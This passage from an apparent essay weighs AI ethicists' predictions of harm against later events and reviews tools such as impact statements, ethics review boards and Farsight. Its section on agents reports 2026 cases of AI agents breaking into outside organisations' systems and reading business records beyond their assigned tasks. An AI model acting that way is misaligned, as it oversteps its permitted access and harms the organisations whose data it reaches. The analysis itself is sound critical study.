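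The filter bubble prediction was too vague to be called simply false. It is a strong and doubtful claim if a bubble means that people hardly ever meet an opposing view, but if it means that recommendations lean towards what a person has already clicked on, it describes how many recommendation systems work. The evidence on more serious effects is mixed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which recommendation systems suggested increasingly extreme material, and also cites counterexamples. Elsewhere it refers to filter bubbles as an existing problem that language models might make worse, so its own prediction rests on a disputed one.

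Lazar's example for targeted advertising is Shoshana Zuboff's 2020 article *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*. He accuses her of imagining that technology companies would control people like puppets. He says research shows that such advertising has modest effects, if any, and cites two works, one of them his own. If he is right, the prediction fails the third test, at least at the scale she described.

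A modest effect can still matter. If a campaign's advertisements changed one vote in a thousand among ten million voters, they would change 10,000 votes, which could decide a close election. The companies also collected the personal data whether or not the advertisements worked, so a critic who had complained only about the data collection would have been more accurate.

The prediction that synthetic media would by itself destroy democratic institutions was clearer, and 2024, when many countries voted, seemed to test it. Lazar thinks the prediction was premature, and cites *AI's Impact on Elections Is Being Overblown*, an article that Felix Simon, Keegan McBride and Sacha Altay published that September. The article came out too early to cover the American election in November, but democratic institutions survived the year.

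A narrower prediction, that political operatives would clone candidates' voices, would have come true. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. Someone who made that prediction in 2022 would have passed the first three tests. A prediction that cloned voices would decide elections would not have passed them. It had more ways to fail, because it also required voters to hear the fake, believe it and act on it in large numbers, and journalists and opponents to do too little about it.

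### Risks labelled "anticipated"

Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 report is unusually easy to check, because it lists 21 risks from language models and marks each as "observed" or "anticipated". The team, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, finished it in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They left out anything that seemed to depend on capabilities several years away. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version at FAccT, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, where they explained that they had identified risks through workshops at DeepMind and then searched the literature for gaps.

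In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues thought that criminals could use future AI coding tools to write malicious software. A person still had to check and correct most code that a model wrote, but the researchers thought later tools might need less and less checking and correction. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described attackers who had used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. According to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), the agency said that attacks which once took days from first entry to final damage now took a few hours.

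This prediction does well on the first three tests, although it gave no date and no estimate of the damage. As a remedy, Weidinger and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers release models carefully and monitor how people use them. That made sense when only a few research groups had direct access to large models, but it is much less useful against tools that anyone can download.

Another anticipated risk was that people would come to think of chatbots as human-like and rely on them too much. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated this with an invented anxious user who asks for therapy or a friend, and an invented chatbot that claims to be a fully qualified therapist. They said there was little research on how people behave with such systems.

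By 2026 the concern about harmful reliance on chatbots was no longer hypothetical. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She said he had become attached to one of the chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. These are allegations about individual cases, so they can't show how common harmful reliance is, or how the same teenagers would have fared without a chatbot.

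If the allegations are right, the 2021 warning identified the mechanism but understated the harm. Besides bad advice, its example of psychological harm was a user's disappointment. The report's closest example to the harm alleged in the later lawsuits appears in a different category, false information. Doctors testing a medical chatbot had asked whether an imaginary patient should kill themselves, and it answered, "I think you should."

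Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) were more direct in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They expected assistants to serve as counsellors and companions, and warned against relationships that rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". But they published it in the same year as the Florida lawsuit, when companion chatbots already had many users, so this part of it barely counts as a prediction.

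In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues said they expected more anticipated risks to become observed ones. Counting how many do is an unreliable measure of foresight, because a risk's label can change when nothing has happened. They classed disinformation as an anticipated risk in 2021 and an observed one in 2022, but the main evidence was the same in both versions: tests in which people couldn't tell a model's fake news from a person's, and a student's machine-written blog post that had fooled readers. The label changed because they had changed the definition. In 2021, a risk counted as anticipated if more work was needed to show it in the real world, but in 2022, evidence of it in the models themselves was enough to count it as observed. Neither version showed that AI-written disinformation was doing much damage.

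Researchers certainly read the warnings. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many earlier lists of AI risks, used the 2022 taxonomy as its starting framework, partly because the taxonomy and its related papers were among the most cited. The fourth test, whether the warnings changed anything, requires more than influence on other researchers. Somebody would have to find a product or a rule that was different because of the taxonomy. DeepMind would be the obvious place to look, since the taxonomy's authors worked there.

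### Agents that exceeded their tasks

In 2026 AI companies repeatedly disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI reported in July that agents being tested had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Khaleej Times reported that by mid-October Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases and OpenAI had apologised for an intrusion into an Australian government website.

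India's CERT-In then reported that several developers had told it about agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, some containing personal data (The Indian Express, *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*). None of the affected organisations had noticed. An unnamed official quoted in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* called the damage relatively limited because the developers had found the intrusions in internal reviews and told the government in time. That assessment was preliminary and depends on the developers having found every intrusion.

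Three earlier works are worth comparing with these events. The oldest is by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who presented it at FAccT, so it is a case of AI ethics looking ahead at its own main conference. They avoided a sharp line between agents and other software. In their account a system becomes more agentic as it

- needs fewer instructions about how to reach a goal
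- affects the world with no person in between
- behaves as though it had a measurable objective
- makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person chooses the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and the person would have less say over which papers it used.

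They argued that economic and military competition, scientific prestige and weak regulation would push developers towards such systems. Existing systems planned badly and made things up, but the authors expected these barriers to be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy". They also rejected the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but insisted that people remain responsible for it.

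The 2026 incidents closely fit this general account. A developer gave an agent a goal but left the method open, and the agent did something the developer hadn't authorised. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, one security executive said that such a system "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

But Chan and colleagues did not really predict the break-ins. They emphasised slower, more social harms: damage that builds up from many small decisions, communities losing the power to govern themselves, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. One of their examples was already under way, since journalists had reported in 2022 that a single rent-setting algorithm might have helped raise rents across the United States. They did say, sensibly, that greater agency would cause harms nobody had identified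 yet, but no later event could have proved this wrong.

Gabriel and colleagues came closer in 2024. They wrote that the more autonomous an assistant is, the greater the potential for accidents from badly specified or misinterpreted instructions. One measure CERT-In recommended in 2026 was to define for every task which systems an agent may touch and which actions it may take, and to treat everything else as forbidden. Somebody could have derived that rule from the 2024 warning. However, the summary by Gabriel and colleagues doesn't indicate who would have the accidents. They were writing about assistants that act for ordinary users, whereas many of the disclosed incidents happened while AI companies were running their own tests and research.

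*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent systems, gave the most specific warning. It contrasts chatbots, which often cause harm when a person acts on their output, with agents, which can cause harm directly, "e.g., autonomously hacking websites". The warning easily passes the first test and appeared more than a year before the 2026 disclosures. But it partly reported known facts, citing earlier research on what agents could do. The 2026 disclosures newly showed that agents would do this to real organisations without being asked.

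Predictions of the incidents became more accurate as the incidents got closer, but also less useful, because there was less time to act on them. Probably none of the three works changed much before July 2026. The companies' reviews eventually caught the intrusions, but a security team has reason to check what its agents have done even if it has never read an ethics paper. The incidents themselves had a more visible effect. The Indian Express connects them with calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to pace the development of frontier AI.

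### Discrimination, and warnings that succeed

Lazar cites algorithmic discrimination as a case in which early warnings worked. People now widely recognise that careless use of machine learning can discriminate against minorities, but he says the damage has been less severe than a reader of the research might reasonably have feared. He credits researchers who exposed the danger, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

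He has no figures for the feared damage or the actual damage, and both would be hard to get. People rejected by a hiring program seldom find out why, so a low number of known cases could mean that discrimination is rare or that it is well hidden. And the Dutch tax authority's fraud hunt did serious damage to the tens of thousands of families it pushed into poverty.

The second test also weakens Lazar's case, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis products that companies were already selling, and Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that hospitals were already using. Lazar allows for this by saying that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early". But if the best-known successes were audits of existing products, they support studying present harms promptly as much as they support anticipating future ones.

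The hardest problem is that a successful warning prevents the harm that would have confirmed it. For example, researchers might warn a bank that its new lending model will turn away reliable borrowers from poor districts, and the bank might drop the model. Nobody is then wrongly refused a loan, but the result would have been the same if the model had been fair all along, or if the bank had never meant to use it. An outsider who sees only that no harm occurred can't tell whether the warning was right.

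Programmers know this problem from the year 2000. Organisations had spent years correcting old software that might read "00" as 1900, and when the date came very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the work had succeeded, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggested exaggeration. But this didn't settle the question, because those countries often relied less on computers and could use corrected software that others had paid for.

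Synthetic media and algorithmic discrimination, two of Lazar's examples, both did less damage than some people feared. He treats the fears about synthetic media as a bad prediction and the fears about discrimination as a good warning. He may be right about both, but the limited damage doesn't justify the distinction, because it is common to both cases. Perhaps the alarm about synthetic media in 2023 made election officials, journalists and social media companies better prepared for fakes in 2024.

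Testing the claim would require comparing systems that researchers had warned about with similar systems they hadn't. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini came close to this for face analysis in 2019, when they retested products from the three companies named in the 2018 study and added two companies it hadn't covered. The three had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while the other two misclassified 22.5% and 31.4% of them. This is good evidence that public criticism changed products, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested the other two in 2018 and they might have improved as well. The comparison also measured errors on a set of photographs rather than harm to people.

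A fuller test would measure both groups twice. Suppose that hiring software and tenant-screening software each reject qualified women 12 percentage points more often than equally qualified men, and researchers publicise the problem in the hiring software only. Three years later, the gap is 5 points in the hiring software and 9 points in the tenant software. Since the tenant software improved by 3 points without a warning, 3 of the hiring software's 7 points of improvement would probably have come anyway, through better data or fear of existing discrimination law, and the warning accounts for about 4.

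Even this might understate the warning's effect. If the makers of the tenant software had read the same papers, some of their 3 points would also be due to the warning. Researchers could check by asking companies for dated records of why they changed a model. The product teams Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed acted mostly when a law or a public scandal required it, which suggests looking for warnings that led to laws or scandals.

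### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Every prediction of harm from future AI assumes something about AI's capabilities, which experts have tended to underestimate. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from specialists and from people with unusually good forecasting records, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. These forecasts are far easier to check than forecasts about democracy, because benchmarks have scores and dates.

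Researchers whose job is to anticipate future AI also underestimate progress. In 2023, Chan and colleagues said they were not claiming that systems with much more agency than those already in development would arrive soon. They were comparing such systems with ACT-1, a program that its makers said could buy something online from a single written command. Three years later, companies were investigating agents that had broken into outside organisations by themselves. If experts underestimate progress, Weidinger and colleagues probably excluded more than they intended when they decided in 2021 to leave out capabilities "several years in the future".

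Models learned to write convincing text sooner than many people had expected, but the elections of 2024 suggest that this changed politics less than some had feared. An ethicist might reasonably assume that capabilities will arrive early, while staying sceptical about how much each will change by itself. But this lesson comes from very few cases, and experts who are often told they are too cautious may start to overshoot.

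### Why the cases don't give a success rate

The table marks the main predictions against the four tests. Several of the marks are debatable.

| Prediction | Specific? | Before the harm? | Did the harm occur? | Did the warning change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bubbles | No | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Advertising that controls people | Partly | Partly, as the advertising existed | Not on the scale predicted | Unclear |
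| Synthetic media deciding the 2024 elections | Yes | Yes | No good evidence of it | Possibly |
| AI help with cyberattacks | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not enough to prevent it |
| Harmful reliance on chatbots | Partly | Yes, in 2021 | Alleged in court, scale unknown | Unclear |
| Agents exceeding their instructions | Partly | Yes | Yes, with limited known damage | Unclear |
| Discrimination by algorithms | Yes | Often not | Yes, scale disputed | Yes, for some products |

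The cases in the table were not chosen at random, so its success rate of about half can't be applied to ethicists' predictions in general. Lazar chose the first three to illustrate bad reasoning, so it is not surprising that they did badly. The papers on agents attract interest now because of what happened in 2026. If no agent had left its assigned task, hardly anyone would be rereading them, and they would be missing from the table instead of counting as failures.

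Selected examples can give a misleading picture of how well earlier predictions turned out. If 200 papers each named five possible harms, and one in twenty of those 1,000 predictions came true, there would be 50 successes and 950 failures. That is a poor record, but an admirer could still fill a chapter with successes alone, and a critic could do the same with failures.

The bias can also make ethicists' record look worse than it is. People remember spectacular failed predictions such as grey goo, but they soon forget a dull warning that led a company to change a default setting, even if they work there.

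The solution is to start from a complete list of predictions written before the results were known. The list could include every anticipated risk in the 2021 report and the predictions in a random sample of papers from FAccT's first five years. Two people would assess each prediction separately, accepting only evidence of harm to people for the third test, and would have to record the failures. Some predictions can't be judged yet. Weidinger and colleagues quote projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that the number of customer service workers would fall by 2029 and that demand for translators would grow rapidly. Both can be checked against figures the bureau will publish.

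## Impact statements, ethics review and tools that prompt researchers to look ahead

Ethicists who try to anticipate harms are sometimes wrong, but most AI researchers don't try. The computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues thought about consequences mainly when a form or a committee required it. Conferences and universities have responded by adding more of these requirements, and other people have built tools that make it easier to anticipate harms.

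Such measures can fail to turn research towards future harms even when everyone cooperates. For example, a researcher might consider the effects of their work on society and add a sentence about biased training data, a harm that others have already documented many times. To succeed, a measure has to get people to think beyond the first few problems that come to mind.

### A paragraph from every author

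In early 2020 NeurIPS announced that every paper must include a statement of its broader impact, covering "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, contrast this with existing checks. University ethics boards consider risks to study participants, and funders that ask about impact focus mostly on benefits. NeurIPS asked about harms from later uses of the work, whether or not the research involved human subjects.

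The requirement had little force. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it didn't apply, and reviewers couldn't reject a paper because of its statement alone, though they could separately flag it for ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 of more than 9,000 submissions to ethics advisers. Of those 13, the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

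*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. One paper in ten effectively opted out, and among theory papers the share was a quarter. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis, and few research teams could spare people for that.

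*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. Most of the 37 had spent less than two hours on their statement, and more than three-quarters believed that nobody had taken the statements into account. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about broader impact, and 92% said examples would have helped. The survey was small and voluntary, so the percentages may not hold for NeurIPS authors in general.

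### How far ahead the statements looked

The best evidence on what the statements contain comes from Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They read 300 of the statements in random order and recorded the subjects covered. The figures below include benefits as well as harms.

| Subject | Share of statements |
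|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Employment | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |

Efficiency and robustness are mainly technical qualities, and authors didn't always explain how they would affect people. Bias and privacy also dominate AI ethics research. The requirement therefore seems to have spread the field's existing concerns to more researchers, which is useful, without making them look further ahead.

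Only 31 of the 300 statements mentioned when an effect might occur, and most of those only distinguished immediate effects from later ones. One said that the work "can in the long run cause positive or negative societal impact", which is true of almost any work. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors had considered only immediate effects, such as those in the next six months. NeurIPS had asked about future consequences without specifying how far ahead.

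Authors were more comfortable discussing technical uncertainty than social uncertainty. Many cautioned that their method relied on certain assumptions or might fail without warning. When discussing effects on society, they often wrote that a malicious person could misuse the work, or added a brief caveat after a list of benefits. One team described ethical problems that could arise from applying its method to real data as an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect".

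The subjects in the table don't show how many statements were about future harms. One of the privacy statements warned that the research might threaten "mental privacy", which was not a common complaint in 2020. Some authors also expected their methods to replace particular workers, such as artists who create realistic visual effects by hand. The requirement prompted some people to look ahead, but perhaps not many, and the statements are usually too vague to tell how many.

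### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They introduced a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, authors could use it for another experiment instead.

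On the checklist, authors now state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects, and they can answer "No" or "N/A" and give a reason. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No", explaining that it briefly mentions a benefit, less fishing for significant results, but doesn't address any harms. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A", giving as its reason that the method is a tool for understanding neural networks.

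These two papers show that an author can complete the checklist honestly without considering a single harm. Two papers can't show how common such answers are, and neither paper is obviously dangerous. The second paper's reason is also fairly weak, because a better understanding of neural networks could help people build more dangerous ones, though one could reasonably reply that this is true of most good research in the field.

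The change also made the policy harder to evaluate. In 2020 anyone could download the statements and count them, but under the checklist, discussion of social effects can appear anywhere in a paper.

### Requirements and invitations

A compulsory statement reaches researchers who would never volunteer one, but they may write as little as possible. Conferences that publish research on AI and music have tried both optional and compulsory statements, which allows a rough comparison. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 papers from ISMIR, which offered authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, and 50 AI-related papers from NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces that requires a statement. The table adds the NeurIPS figures from Ashurst and colleagues.

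| Conference | Rule | Papers with a statement | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional | 28% | Copyright, lost jobs, bias |
| NIME 2024–25 | Compulsory | 98% | Funding, consent, sources of data |
| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory, with an opt-out | 90% | Privacy, bias, robustness |

Requiring a statement clearly gets more authors to write one. But NIME's guidelines cover funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most authors there wrote a paragraph about those things. At ISMIR, where statements were voluntary, authors wrote more about how their work might affect other people. Even so, in eight of the 37 statements they didn't discuss the work's consequences, and in six of those they reported only that an ethics board had approved the project.

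The wording of the question may therefore matter as much as whether authors have to answer it. A conference that wants authors to look ahead could ask for one harm that nobody has documented, who would suffer it, and what would have to happen first. Someone who had built a better voice synthesiser might answer that thieves could use it to steal the savings of older people who bank by phone, if banks continued to identify customers by voice. Once such thefts had been documented, later authors would have to name a different harm.

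This might produce some silly answers. Prunkl and colleagues also warn that very prescriptive guidance encourages standard replies, while too little guidance leaves people unsure what to write. They suggest prizes for good statements and access to outside experts, which would give authors a reason to spend more than two hours on a statement.

### Objections after the research is finished

By the time authors submit a paper, they have usually collected the data and done most of the experiments. If writing the impact statement persuades them that the project was a bad idea, they have a strong incentive not to say so. Reviewers face a similar problem when they object to a finished paper.

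*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied what authors do after such an objection at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers for ethics review, and 1,857 of those were later rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found new versions of 446 of them and checked whether the authors had addressed the concern.

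| What the authors changed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, authors left the research itself unchanged. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing people's identities from data, adding safety tests or restricting access to what they released. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but abandoned them once the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference might not notice it.

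The 17% figure may overstate the flags' effect, because some authors might have made the same changes without a flag, and the study has no comparison group of similar papers that reviewers didn't flag. It may also understate the effect, because the study found new versions of only about a quarter of the rejected papers and would miss anyone who abandoned a project because of the objection, which could be the largest effect.

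Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, which would make objections harder to escape. They also recommend that conferences review the ethics of projects at an early stage, so authors could act on objections while changes were still easy to make.

### Stanford's condition for a grant

Stanford University has tried early review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran with a Stanford institute that funds AI research. It has four steps:

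1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how the design of the project applies those principles.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to an ethics panel.
3. The panel, whose members come from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science, discusses each project. It may raise new risks, suggest collaborators or meet the researchers, who then respond.
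4. The panel makes a recommendation. The institute takes the final decision, but doesn't release any money until the process is complete.

Bernstein and colleagues give the example of software to help students stay in education. It might learn to concentrate on students who are easy to retain and neglect those most likely to leave. The researchers building it could respond by recruiting a specialist in inclusive education and testing whether the software works for different groups. This change is much simpler to make before they have built anything.

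The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for at least one further response on every large proposal and 29% of the small ones. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Many wanted more help working out the risks.

This is encouraging, especially beside the finding on ICLR papers, but the two percentages aren't comparable. Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers, while Stanford's researchers reported their own impressions. An "influence" on design could also be small, and people who have just received a grant may rate the process that released it more favourably.

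The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the inclusion of affected people in the research, harmful uses of the results, and whether the data represented everyone. Harmful uses may lie some way in the future, but the other three are standard subjects in AI ethics. An early review can make researchers act sooner on a familiar problem without helping anyone discover a new one.

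A British trial is stronger evidence that timing alone isn't enough. Prunkl and colleagues report that nanoscientists applying for public funding had to list possible environmental, health and social effects of their work. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory accidents. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had involved specialists from other disciplines, as Stanford's panel does.

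The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme shows that compulsory early review can be administered on a larger scale. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, all applicants completed an ethics checklist, and staff or outside experts examined the proposals in line for funding. But a checklist of recognised issues is better suited to finding those issues than ones not yet recognised.

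### Warnings while someone is building an application

Many people now build AI applications by writing instructions for an existing language model, and never apply for a grant or submit a paper. Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a free tool from researchers at Google and elsewhere, is meant for them. As someone writes the instructions for, say, a translation program, a symbol shows how concerned they should be. Clicking on it brings up news reports about similar applications that went wrong, along with a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. The user can then open a diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and then to particular harms, and can edit or add to any of it.

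Wang and colleagues first tested early designs with ten Google employees who had written such instructions before. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI normally considered harms when writing them, but three of the four with that expertise did. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the ten employees rated AI-generated uses 4.1 on average, AI-generated harms 3.8 and reports of related incidents 3.3.

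They then tested the finished tool on 42 people. After using it, participants were better at identifying on their own the harms an application might cause, and they rated it as more useful and easier to use than existing resources. Participants also said it encouraged them to think "beyond immediate harms". They paid more attention to people who would never use the application and to harms that lead to other harms.

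This comes closer to foresight than most of the NeurIPS statements did. For example, someone building a translation program might start with the risk of a wrong word, then think of a patient who misreads a dose, and finally of a clinic that stops paying interpreters because the program is usually right. The last harm develops more slowly than the first and is harder to reverse. But the study doesn't show that people will still look for such harms months later, when a deadline is close and the warning symbol has become familiar. Farsight also doesn't help them prevent the harms they find.

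### Imagining that the project has failed

A team can run a premortem without software. Team members imagine that their project has already failed and spend two minutes writing down reasons. A facilitator then asks each person in turn for one reason, and continues until the group has recorded them all. Some versions add a search for root causes or remedies. Taking turns helps because a junior engineer who has noticed a problem can mention it before the manager reassures everyone.

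Dorton, Ministero and colleagues (2023), in *Foresight for ethical AI*, argue that premortems could reveal harms from AI. They use the example of software that predicts where crimes will occur, and list four causes of the harm it did:

- police officers weren't trained to enter data consistently
- some police manipulated the figures to make crime appear lower
- biased records gained an appearance of objectivity, so that predictions helped to fulfil themselves
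- officers had no instructions about what to do with the predictions

Premortems on other projects had identified risks like the first, second and fourth causes, but not the third. This gap matters because the third cause is the one AI ethicists have written about most. For that cause, Dorton and colleagues recommend war games, in which experienced people act out how a system would be used. The argument also relies on hindsight, since nobody reports running a premortem on the policing software before its release.

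A more basic difficulty with premortems is that a harmful project may succeed. A team developing an AI shopping agent would probably imagine bad reviews, wrong purchases and lawsuits. It might not think of a customer without an agent who has to pay £50 for a kettle, because that happens only if the agent becomes popular. The facilitator could instead ask the team to imagine that the agent has sold extremely well and that, ten years later, the public wants to ban it. Dorton and colleagues leave open whether a premortem can be aimed at ethical harms in this way.

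### Language models that suggest harms

Language models can list many possible harms in seconds, and worry about annoying a manager doesn't limit the list. In an early tool of this kind, which Farsight later built on, a model generated the people a classification program might affect and short stories about what could happen to them. Its developers evaluated it by interviewing researchers in responsible AI. Such interviews can show that experts find the suggestions sensible, but experts may find a suggestion sensible because they have heard it before.

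Models may well suggest familiar harms, because they learn from existing text, and far more of it is about biased hiring and stolen data than about, say, what haggling software might do to village shops. But a model can also combine familiar facts in a new way, as people do. Farsight's news reports are more limited than its generated suggestions, because the tool selects them from past incidents that resemble the user's application, so they can show only harms that have already happened.

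A shared model could also make everyone overlook the same things. Suppose ten teams are building similar products, and each has a 20% chance of noticing an unusual harm. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 89%. If all ten rely on the same list from a model, and that list has a 20% chance of including the harm, the chance falls to 20%, even though each team is as likely to notice the harm as before. The real difference would be smaller, because teams read the same news and so wouldn't be fully independent.

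This matters less for people who would otherwise have considered no harms, because a list of familiar problems is a clear improvement for them. Ethicists looking for undocumented harms are more affected, and should probably write their own list before they see the model's.

A fair test of novelty would use a model whose training data ended before a product was released. Researchers would give the model and a group of people the same description of the product, ask both to list possible harms, and compare the lists with the harms that later came to light. They would need a separate count for harms that were already well documented when the training data ended. Otherwise, a model could score highly by predicting bias and privacy problems for every product.

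### Longer lists and avoided harms

These measures protect people only if a researcher notices a possible harm and changes the project because of it. The change then has to work, and it has to remain when other people turn the research into a product. Farsight's user study gives evidence about whether people notice harms, and the Stanford survey and the study of ICLR papers give evidence about whether researchers change their projects. None of the three followed a project far enough to find out whether anyone was better off.

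Following projects for longer would help, but a single university would still struggle to detect whether its reviews prevented harm. If one project in twenty eventually caused serious harm, about two of Stanford's 41 projects would do so. If review prevented one of those two cases, nobody could distinguish that from luck. Several universities could pool their results, or assessors could judge whether each change to a project would have mattered and whether it was still in place five years later.

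*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that ethics approval before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that a review afterwards should complement it. For AI, such a review could compare the harms that researchers expected with the ones that occurred. The NeurIPS statements would be a good place to start, because they are six years old and Ashurst and colleagues have published them as a dataset.

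## Changes to research agendas, funding and collaboration

Impact statements and early reviews are meant to make researchers think harder about projects they have already chosen. Other proposals would change which projects ethicists choose, who pays for them and who works together. Hardly anyone has tested these proposals in AI, so most of the evidence comes from genetics or from counts of papers.

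### Deciding which AI to build

Ethicists usually start work once there is a product to examine, which the economist Juan Mateos-Garcia thinks is too late. In *Get In Early*, an essay in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2021), he observed that even research involving affected communities tends to take the AI systems as given. He wanted ethicists to also study which techniques AI researchers pursue or neglect, and whether some should be developed at all.

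He saw the paper on large language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues as an example to follow. It examined how biased each model was and also questioned whether companies should keep building larger ones. He also thought ethicists had ignored AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, because it raised few worries about privacy or fairness. Yet such programs might concentrate science in a few private laboratories, or lead scientists to neglect problems that don't suit prediction. His own research on the Covid-19 pandemic suggested that AI researchers had focused on analysing medical scans, which suited deep learning but was of limited use to doctors.

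*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) argues that if everyone pursues quick benefits, AI could become locked into techniques that turn out worse in the long run, so it may be worth continuing to develop several until people know more about their merits and dangers. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger identify economies of scale and problems of collective choice as two processes that reduce this variety. For example, a doctoral student who works on the most popular technique gets better tools and more colleagues, so almost every student might choose it, even if most would prefer a more varied field.

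Funding a wider variety of techniques slows progress somewhat in the short term. An agency that moves ten of its hundred grants from the leading technique to neglected ones will probably get fewer useful results next year. Companies that have invested billions in the leading technique will also object, as Mateos-Garcia expected Google to.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows early on which technique will work. According to Mateos-Garcia, Bender and colleagues argued in their paper that large models gave an illusion of progress and diverted talent from the alternatives. Those models have since improved enormously, and a public funder that had abandoned them in 2021 would have lost touch with the systems it most needed to understand, although the paper's criticisms of training data and environmental impact would still stand. This is a reason to fund several techniques instead of trying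 to pick the most ethical one. Nesta, the British innovation foundation where Mateos-Garcia worked, similarly wants research policy to consider AI's direction as well as its volume.

### Questions five to fifteen years ahead

Whittlestone's case for medium-term research, published by the University of Cambridge, responds to the Collingridge dilemma. She hopes for a "sweet spot" 5 to 15 years ahead, where current trends still offer some evidence of AI's effects but the effects are not yet entrenched. Researchers would look for actions that help across many possible futures. For example, a rule that lets customers take their AI agent's records to a rival company would be useful whether agents improved quickly or slowly, while a licensing system for superhuman agents would be useful only if they improved quickly.

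She doesn't ask every group to change its subject, so the cost could be modest. But the work needs long collaborations with AI researchers, who can say which future technical developments are plausible, and they are expensive and busy.

Researchers who take a medium-term view can still make poor judgements. Whittlestone warned, for example, that fake online personas run by language models might corrupt public information badly enough to destroy the foundations of democracy. The 2024 elections gave little support to fears on that scale. Her warning about AI in critical infrastructure was vaguer and is harder to assess. The case for medium-term research therefore rests mostly on the argument that somebody has to do it. Such research may also fall into the "dead zone" between presentists and futurists that Baum feared.

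### Anticipatory social research

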